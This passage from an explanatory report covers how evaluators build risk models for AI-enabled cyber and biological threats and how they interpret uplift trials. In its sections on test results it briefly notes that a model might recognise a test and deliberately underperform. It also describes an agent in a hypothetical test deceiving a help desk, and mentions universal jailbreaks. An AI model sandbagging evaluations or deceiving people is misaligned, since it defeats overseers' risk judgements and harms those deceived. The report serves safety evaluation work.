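In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using more general networks to set risk thresholds. They criticise companies for treating thresholds as strict yes-or-no lines and for using vague terms such as "meaningful". The proposed network would estimate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. It could also infer the most likely causes of an increase in successful attacks.

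The paper uses phishing as an example. Its variables include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how much of the work AI can automate, and how many attacks take place. Evidence for each can come from different sources, such as capability tests, red teaming, threat intelligence and surveys of past attacks.

Some of this evidence fits its node well. For personalisation, Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them. Of the recipients, 54% clicked on the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing and about the same share as for messages by human experts. The number of attacks is harder to interpret. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but AI is only one possible cause, and security companies, which publish much of the data, may exaggerate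 threats to sell their products.

The Berkeley team chose Bayesian networks partly because they can combine sparse data with expert opinion. Environmental scientists and shipping researchers already use them for this purpose. But attackers change their methods, so somebody has to regularly review which nodes and arrows belong in the network and update the probabilities. The team suggests testing whether a network given only earlier data can predict later incidents.

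*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare the SaferAI and Berkeley proposals. It finds no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods.

### Choosing the next test

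A numerical risk model can help evaluators decide what to test next. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues recommend running the experiments that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. To find them, evaluators can run a sensitivity analysis, varying one factor at a time to see how much the estimate of harm changes.

Suppose a new AI model comes out, and the evaluators in the invented example are unsure how much it helps the criminal groups. They keep $10 million a year as their best guess but have the following ranges for three of the inputs.

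| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Resulting yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | $9 million to $11 million |
| Probability of taking control of it | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | $5 million to $20 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.5 million to $3 million | $5 million to $30 million |

A better test of break-ins would hardly change the estimate. Damage per success has the widest range, but a capability test can't narrow it much, and evaluators would need better records of past attacks to do so. The next capability test should therefore cover taking control of a network. Even this test may not be worth running if it can't affect a decision. If the company would add safeguards only when the expected harm exceeds $25 million, no result of this test could raise the estimate above that threshold on its own.

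Real risk models do not always give such a clear answer. Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in their nine scenarios.

Their work was more helpful in showing where a test was missing. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. So the experts, human or simulated, had to use an AI model's results on hacking challenges to estimate how well it could deceive an employee. This matters most for phishing, the scenario with the largest estimated uplift from 2025 AI. A test like the phishing experiment that the Berkeley researchers cite could replace some of this guesswork. It would have to involve people, making it slower and more expensive than another set of hacking challenges, but more hacking challenges wouldn't measure social engineering.

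Evaluators might sometimes reduce more uncertainty by repeating an existing test after giving the AI model better tools and further training than by testing another step in a scenario. If weak elicitation or sandbagging has lowered the model's scores, the estimates in every scenario that relies on them will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a network explicitly included this possibility, it would have more influence than any other input.

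### Are the numbers worth having?

An estimate of $10 million a year can look much more certain than the guesses that went into it. Adding detail to the risk model does not necessarily help. An expert who estimates whether a state could break into a network may draw on knowledge of many possible methods. If the model divides the break-in into specific methods, it may leave some out, and experts may imagine different versions of each one. Murray and colleagues therefore try not to split a step when splitting it would introduce more error than a single overall judgement.

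Another response is to aim for less precision. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying an AI system's failure rate on a benchmark by how common such situations are in real use and by how severe the harm would be. Its stated goal is "structural clarity", including finding the right order of magnitude, rather than precise prediction. An order-of-magnitude estimate would be enough to tell a risk of $10 million from one of $1 billion, but not to decide whether a model falls just above or below a threshold.

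Even the order of magnitude can be uncertain when data are sparse. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion for the yearly damage from cybercrime worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that. The two figures measure different things, since most victims never report to the FBI and the larger figure includes spending on defence, but an evaluator who chose the wrong one would get a very different baseline. Anterola and colleagues set many of their other inputs themselves, for illustration. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a number.

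Records of attacks that involve AI are improving. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts real ones by the tactics and techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, the same database that SaferAI used for its steps. This can show where in an attack attackers use AI. But to estimate how often a step succeeds, researchers also need to know about failed attempts and attacks that nobody noticed. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

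The indicators can also go out of date. In December 2025, an AI model that could complete all of Cybench was still hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos completed it in 2026. SaferAI's estimates for the factors tied to Cybench stop at this level, so they would be the same for Mythos and any more capable model. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Axios, tests meant to remain difficult for years become saturated "in months". Each new benchmark requires a new set of estimates, which could take the experts another month. Simulated experts would be much faster, but their low estimates for quantities are a reason not to rely on them yet.

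The engineers who developed this kind of analysis had an easier task. The Reactor Safety Study, published in the US in 1975, estimated the probability of a nuclear disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace can specify how a system might fail, while general-purpose AI has many more uses and operates in open-ended environments. Nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement where they lack data, but they have had decades to refine the practice.

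In reply to such objections, Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers helps experts find out where they disagree. In the malware study, both groups could have answered "somewhat" if the team had asked only whether AI would help the criminals. Their estimates of 33% and 60% revealed a disagreement about whether hacking challenges resemble real malware development, which researchers can investigate. This is a good reason to build numerical risk models now, but it does not make the resulting totals reliable enough for a release decision. Agreement among the experts would not make them reliable either, since a whole panel can be wrong.

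Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the real figures stay flat, there is a strong reason to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. In practice, AI models and attackers' behaviour change at the same time, so it may be unclear whether AI caused an increase or why an expected one did not appear. A controlled trial largely avoids this problem, so Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before uplift studies begin.

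## How a result changes a risk model

A test result can change a value in a risk model, such as the probability that an attacker completes a certain step. It can also change the model's structure, meaning the actors, steps and routes it contains. Jackson and colleagues explain how to build a Bayesian network in two stages, in which people first decide which variables belong in the network and how they affect each other, and then assign the probabilities. A computer can update the probabilities when a new score comes in, but it won't add missing variables.

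### Changing a value

Suppose evaluators think a ransomware gang has a 20% chance of getting its program past a company's security software. A new AI model does far better than earlier ones on realistic tests of this step, so they raise the figure to 40% but keep the gang, its victims and the steps of the attack the same in the risk model.

Evaluators can't turn raw scores into a value without knowing how hard the tasks were. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends running tests at several levels of difficulty and plotting the success rate at each. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10%. This method depends on accurate difficulty ratings. Cybench rates a challenge by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which works well for its own challenges. But Gekker and colleagues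 point out that some cryptography challenges take a long time only because a computer has to try many possible answers. If evaluators rated these as hard, a model that solved one would seem more capable than it is.

A higher score does not always mean a higher risk. Irregular gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks by themselves. An agent that can only write targeted phishing emails does not pose this threat, but the same skill matters a great deal once the agent also knows the basics of exploiting flaws and moving through a network. Scores that don't yet affect the risk estimate are therefore worth recording.

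### Changing the structure

Some results show that a step in a risk model is not a real barrier. Suppose evaluators assumed that evading security software was a gang's bottleneck. In a trial, volunteers get past the software as often without AI as with it, because a public tool already does the job. AI help with this step then adds little to the risk, and the evaluators have to find out what does hold gangs back.

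A result may also show that a different actor matters. For example, evaluators may expect beginners to gain the most from an AI model, but find that the beginners in their trial can't tell good advice from bad and gain almost nothing, while experienced programmers finish in a third of the usual time. The risk model then needs to cover experienced programmers, who have a different baseline and may choose different victims.

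A test can also reveal a path that is missing from the risk model. Suppose evaluators plant a flaw in a simulated company's website and expect an agent to break in through it. Instead, the agent writes to the help desk, pretends to be an employee who forgot their password, and gets a new one. Changing the probabilities in the risk model would not account for this route. The evaluators have to add it and start testing how well the AI model can deceive people.

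Real attacks can require the same kind of revision. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A risk model in which AI only advises a human attacker could not represent the second case, whatever its probabilities.

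Evaluators can't foresee everything, so Gekker and colleagues and UK AISI expect to keep refining their risk models while they develop tests. One company's safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, includes part of this cycle. If the company finds that a model can enable a catastrophic scenario from start to finish, it says it will carry out a new threat modelling exercise and design new tests for any new scenarios it identifies.

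### Results that should change nothing

A test is contaminated if the AI model may have seen the answers in training. Suppose a model scores 90% on a biology quiz, and the evaluators then find the questions and answers on an old web page. The score may reflect memory alone, so they should leave the risk model unchanged and write new questions. Gekker and colleagues describe a clear case from a hacking test in which a model had to extract a hidden flag from a file. The model wrote out a command and correctly predicted its output without ever opening the file.

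Poor elicitation causes the opposite error. If a model scores 10% because it refused most of the questions, that score is not a reason to lower an estimate, although a high score under the same conditions would still count as evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a company could release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards if the model recognised a test and deliberately underperformed. Trials with people can also produce misleadingly low results. Zhang notes that if participants get too little time compared with the attackers in the scenario, the study may underestimate real attackers even if the AI model is very capable.

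The format of a test can hide progress too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, discuss the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a version in which each question had one correct option. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked the models to select every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The first version was probably too easy to separate the models, so their identical scores were not evidence that they would be equally helpful to an attacker.

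Other results are irrelevant to every step in the scenario. If a model improves on questions about the history of computer viruses, the ransomware estimate should stay the same. Before discarding such a result, evaluators should check whether the risk model is missing a step that would use the ability.

### Telling two risk models apart

The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators disagree about why 95% of beginners fail at a harmless laboratory task. In one risk model, the barrier is knowledge, so help from an AI model that knows the procedure would raise a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 40%. In the other, the barrier is hands-on skill, so the AI model's advice would leave the chance at 5%. The evaluators give each risk model a probability of 0.5, and they give the same probability to the AI model knowing the procedure.

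The first test is a quiz that reliably shows whether the AI model has the relevant knowledge, and the model gets a high score. The quiz involves no beginners and no laboratory work, so this score was equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability of each stays at 0.5. But the score raises the estimate of what the AI model knows, which raises a beginner's estimated chance of success with its help from about 14% to 22.5%.

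The evaluators then run a trial in which half of the beginners can use the AI model, and they find no uplift. They had judged that this result would have a probability of 0.8 if skill is the barrier and 0.2 if knowledge is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that skill is the barrier is now:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the evaluators could run only a tiny trial, they might well miss a real effect. Even if knowledge is the barrier, the trial would have a 0.6 probability of finding no uplift, so that result would raise the probability that skill is the barrier only to about 0.57. The table compares the three results. In the calculations for both trials, the starting probability is 0.5 and the evaluators have already run the quiz.

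| Result | Probability of this result if skill is the barrier | Probability of this result if knowledge is the barrier | Probability afterwards that skill is the barrier | Beginner's estimated chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quiz score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| No uplift in a trial | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12% |
| No uplift in a tiny trial | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 20% |

A test can change the structure of a risk model only if rival risk models predict different results. In biology, the dispute is over how much hands-on skill matters, and more quizzes would not settle it, however hard the questions were. In April 2026, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed knowledge tests. Such results are strong evidence about what a model knows, but they do little to settle the dispute over hands-on skill.

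A larger trial has more statistical power, meaning a greater chance of detecting an effect that exists. In the example, if knowledge is the barrier, the larger trial would detect uplift 80% of the time and the tiny one only 40% of the time. About five independent tiny trials, all finding no uplift, would shift the probabilities as far as one larger trial with the same result. A tiny trial that did find uplift would be more informative than one that didn't, since it would lower the probability that skill is the barrier from 0.5 to about 0.33. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators who simulate threats to aim for enough power to detect meaningful effects.

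Bayes' rule can only move probability between the hypotheses that evaluators have listed. If the real barrier is getting materials, and the trial's organisers supply them, the trial won't reveal that barrier. Evaluators can reserve some probability for "something else" and treat a result that is unlikely under every listed hypothesis as a sign that the list is incomplete.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts about a trial that tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work, before the results came out. The median forecaster expected 27% of the participants with AI to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

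Forecasters had also estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. After 65 of them learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. They had also seen each other's predictions, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

Such a small change makes sense if novices' laboratory skill is only one of several barriers to an outbreak. The forecasters also said how their estimates would change if a future trial found more uplift. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. Anyone who repeats the trial can compare these estimates with the ones the forecasters give after seeing the new results.

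### Testing only where the risk model already looks

Evaluators who use a risk model to choose every test learn only about the steps it contains. If an AI model does badly on all of those steps, the danger seems low, even if attackers would take another route. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem when they checked reactors against a fixed list of possible accidents. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 came from a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that was hard to predict with this kind of analysis.

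Evaluators can check a risk model by spending part of the testing budget outside its current scenarios, for example by giving red teamers a broad goal and no prescribed steps. UK AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the others. Jackson and colleagues suggest asking whether the risk model is missing important variables.

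It also helps to give somebody the job of proving the risk model wrong. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that a system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought they would do better to try to show that it was unsafe.

### Explaining away alarming results

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes how a series of alarming results can leave people's conclusions unchanged. When an AI model does very well on biology questions, critics say anyone could look up the answers. When it matches doctoral students on questions that are hard to search for, they reply that laboratory work requires more than facts. If it can also troubleshoot experiments, they say a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. Even if it helped beginners in a laboratory, some experts would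 still have credible objections. Righetti calls this a "weird one-directionality" because people are reassured when a model fails a test but never convinced when it succeeds.

Each objection may be correct. A further barrier deserves more weight if it was in the risk model before the test, or if its supporters can name a result that would show it isn't there. Otherwise they can always add another barrier. In the invented example, supporters of the knowledge hypothesis could similarly defend their hypothesis after the trial found no uplift, by saying that the trial was too short and that they had expected this result all along.

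Writing down beforehand what each result would mean makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a reporting standard under which developers state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. The standard also asks developers to specify what would show that their overall conclusion was wrong. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and calls for further testing. So even a good plan for a single test may not specify which result would be alarming enough to act on.

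Companies' reports have not gone this far. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published in spring 2025, before the standard. None of the companies gave concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions about chemical and biological risks. They may have set such conditions internally, but outsiders couldn't hold them to unpublished conditions.

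Righetti wants people to agree in advance on tests that are hard and realistic enough to justify costly action. He suggests a trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. He is not sure how many would have to succeed, and asks whether 5% would be enough or 50%. A commenter on the post noted that both groups might do well. That would be bad news, but safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce the danger, because people could succeed without AI. The trial's designers would also need to decide beforehand how to respond to that result.

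Experts may predict that a result would raise their risk estimate, then leave the estimate unchanged when the result arrives. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The experts thought this would take until 2030, but o3 did it within months of the survey. Parry and colleagues questioned a different panel after o3's release, and its median estimate for 2028 was also 0.3%. The two surveys asked different questions as well, so this does not prove that anyone ignored their own prediction. To find out, researchers would have to ask the original experts again.

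### Reading every high score as danger

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and raise their risk estimate whenever a score goes up. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers useful questions to ask first. They include which bottleneck the AI model removes or weakens, which physical constraints and human tasks remain, and whether the same capability could help defenders.

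Suppose a new AI model finds software flaws twice as fast as the previous one. If criminals already know of more unrepaired flaws than they can exploit, the extra speed gives them little. Software companies could use the same model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so the estimated harm might hardly change or might even fall. It would rise if criminals could also use the model to exploit flaws at scale, but measuring that ability would need a separate test.

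Comparing a score with a suitable baseline is another check, although it can make the score look more worrying. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

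### Letting ease of measurement choose the risks

Touzet and colleagues find that what researchers quantify depends more on which measurements are available than on which scenarios deserve priority. Hacking challenges are cheaper to run than tests of social engineering, so after a few years evaluators could have precise estimates for hacking and only guesses for deception. People also tend to give numbers too much weight, even when the numbers are not very relevant. A company might then put most of its effort into the steps it can measure.

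Evaluators can rank the steps in a risk model by how much they contribute to the risk before looking at which tests exist. Touzet and colleagues describe one method, fault tree analysis, which starts from a harmful outcome and works backwards to the smallest combinations of events that could cause it. The evaluators can then mark which of those events they have tested and how well each test represents the real task. An untested step should keep its wide range of possible values, even if the AI model has done badly on every step that was easy to measure.

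## Biology: from question sets to laboratory trials

Evaluators of biological risk started with written plans and exam questions, which were easiest to test, and later moved to laboratory trials. Between 2023 and 2026, the results changed their view of what hinders would-be attackers.

### The 2023 planning study

To test whether an AI model would improve attackers' plans, researchers at RAND in 2023 randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If AI had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 64% of such studies.

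With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. The teams also used models from the summer of 2023 with their usual safeguards, so the result was weak evidence about later models, or about a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

### Knowledge tests

Evaluators could repeat knowledge tests with every new large language model (LLM). In the Virology Capabilities Test, human experts scored 22.1% on questions within their own speciality. Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. All the models Anthropic tested were above the expert baseline, so the company reported the scores only to show the trend.

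UK AISI found the same pattern with its own troubleshooting questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested did. The best model scored almost 90% higher than biologists, who got 44%. On questions with photographs, like those a novice might take of a failed experiment, no model beat the experts until mid-2025.

These scores made it hard to argue that a novice would get stuck for lack of expert advice. But the question sets involved no novices and no physical work.

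### A small laboratory pilot

Many biologists thought the physical work would stop most novices. It depends partly on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words or that people leave out of written instructions. For example, an experienced biologist may know by sight when a reaction is ready.

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without AI. That left little room for AI to help, so the pilot was a poor test of uplift. It was more informative about the baseline, and suggested to Anthropic that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many had said, though a pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures could not settle that question.

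*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a similar pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory ran with employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The results were consistent with some uplift, but the study was too small to measure it. Both pilots showed that a useful trial would need many more people and harder tasks.

### The planning trials and the decision on safeguards

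Meanwhile, Anthropic went back to evaluating written plans. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other participants could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The table shows the results from Anthropic's February 2026 report, with the threshold converted into a score.

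| Access | Average score | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |
| Threshold for stronger safeguards | 70% | 2.8 times |

Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but 70% is well within the margin of error of its result. Every participant's plan still contained mistakes that would have stopped it from working. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would cause many attackers to fail.

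Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. It released the model in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and described this as a precaution. Sonnet 4, which had scored lower, kept the ordinary safeguards.

The decision also changed which models got a trial. Anthropic now requires ASL-3 safeguards for any model with general capabilities at or above Opus 4's, and reserves its expensive planning trials for weaker models, where the result could still affect whether they need those safeguards. This saves effort but leaves the least evidence of this kind about the strongest models. In February 2026, the company's figure for planning uplift still came from Opus 4, although its most capable model by then was Opus 4.6.

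### The trial with 153 novices

Anthropic followed up its pilot by co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Both organisations funded the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. It randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied a goal for each task and an inventory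 of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The trial mainly measured how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had overestimated both rates. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide. AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

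Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that AI did not help them.

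Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. On 21 of the 22 smaller steps that make up the four main tasks, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

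Participants' activity records help explain why the benefit was so small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

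### Why protocols can improve when laboratory results don't

UK AISI reported a much larger effect in December 2025. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, a set of laboratory instructions, for producing a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier AI model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as feasible if no essential part was missing. The institute checked its marking scheme by testing some AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

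Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 does not make success 4.7 times as likely. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. If only 5% had succeeded without AI, the same odds ratio would give a success rate of about 20% with it.

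An invented example shows how both findings could be true. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who have a feasible protocol from 20% to 54%, and one in ten novices with a feasible protocol can carry it out. The share who succeed in the laboratory then nearly triples, from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial with about 76 people in each group, one or two would be expected to succeed without AI and about four with it, a difference that researchers probably could not distinguish from chance.

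The studies also measured different things. CSIS compares the two results and says the UK study substantiated "protocol writing, not production". A person with a good protocol still has to follow it, notice when something has gone wrong and fix it. If those steps are the hard part, a better protocol may not raise the final success rate. The existing results fit both this explanation and the one in the example.

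A third study found that novices can get useful answers from AI when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy across several biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which is higher than the 22.1% that Anthropic gives for experts. So the poor laboratory results cannot simply mean that novices are unable to use a chatbot. They may struggle more when the work lasts weeks and they have to decide for themselves what to ask.

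### Anthropic's two threat models

Anthropic's February 2026 report separates two threats that earlier evaluations had often treated together.

The first threat model concerns known chemical and biological weapons. The actors are individuals or small groups with limited resources and a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. AI could raise them to the level of experts. Among these weapons, Anthropic gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It thinks an attacker would need many separate chemical attacks to cause comparable harm, which would give the authorities more chances to intervene.

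This account of the attacker affects the safeguards as well as the tests. Anthropic expects the work to take months and a novice to need help with dozens of questions, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different questions. Anthropic says it is not confident that this expectation is right. If a single long conversation were enough, a brief lapse in the safeguards would matter much more.

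In the second threat model, moderately resourced actors, such as teams backed by experts or secret state programmes, develop new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. AI would help with ideas and design, as a team of leading scientists would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* adds that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a model can't rely on a user's stated purpose.

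Tests for the second threat need expert participants and open-ended research tasks. On questions about creative biological engineering, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. But when experts with doctorates used it to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided that 1.8 or more would rule out the danger. Other specialists found the model useful for searching the literature and producing many ideas quickly, but said it was overconfident, invented citations and often could not tell good ideas from implausible ones.

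The results of the two tests of Opus 4.6 appear to conflict. The plans are closer to the scenario and deserve more weight, although they don't show what a team could do if it checked its work over several months. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for new weapons, and until it does, even a high score is only a general warning sign.

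In February Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. It said that its best-protected models potentially met the threshold for helping people make known weapons. By August 2026 it was acting as though its models had crossed that threshold, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. It did not think the models could replace the scarce human expertise needed for new weapons, and it rated both risks as low. It also retroactively changed its February rating for known weapons from very low to low, as Mowshowitz notes.

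These ratings depend on safeguards as well as on what the models can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not cover some use from May 2025 to April 2026. Capability tests could not have revealed this gap, but it affects how many people could have obtained the help that the tests measure.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

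OpenAI also took a precautionary approach when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In its 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said the model gave accurate and occasionally useful information, but judged that its answers were generally not complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. It therefore concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

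The three companies had similar evidence. Their models did well on questions, but it was unclear how much they helped in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out the danger, while Google DeepMind based its conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro on what the model's answers lacked.

### Deciding in advance what counts as uplift

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons risks that requires evaluators to settle these questions before a trial. Its "threshold exceedance criteria" cover who may take part, which attacks the trial includes and how large an improvement must be to count.

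For the biological trial, participants must have passed at least one relevant university-level course but not completed a degree in the field. The attack must aim for at least 100 casualties, and the plan must cover the main stages from getting materials to avoiding the authorities. Participants work in three groups:

- Group A plans without AI on the first day and revises the plan with AI on the second.
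- Group B plans without AI and then stops.
- Group C plans with AI from the start.

Comparing Group C with the first-day plans of the other two groups shows how much AI helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing Group A's two versions is meant to show how much it helps them improve one. AI counts as giving "material uplift" only if at least one measure of the plans' quality improves in both comparisons, and each improvement is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Further criteria cover the quality of the AI's instructions and how likely the plans are to succeed.

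The team tried the framework on an unreleased Amazon model with 527 participants. Each received a description of an imaginary attacker with a motive and a limited budget ($7,500 in every domain except nuclear). Sixty-seven experts graded the participants' plans without knowing who had used AI.

| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
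|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | Not part of the scenario |

Experts thought the model's instructions were about equally good for chemical and radiological weapons, but only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the main criterion. An evaluator who had tested only the quality of the instructions would have rated the two risks the same. Before wider release, Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters. In a second test with the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

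This result also bears on how companies choose which threats to evaluate, because the only domain with confirmed uplift was one that Anthropic had left out of its February report. Anthropic excluded radiological and nuclear weapons on the grounds that access to materials limits them more than knowledge does. Amazon's trial tested plans for getting materials, but nobody had to obtain any, so its result is compatible with Anthropic's reasoning.

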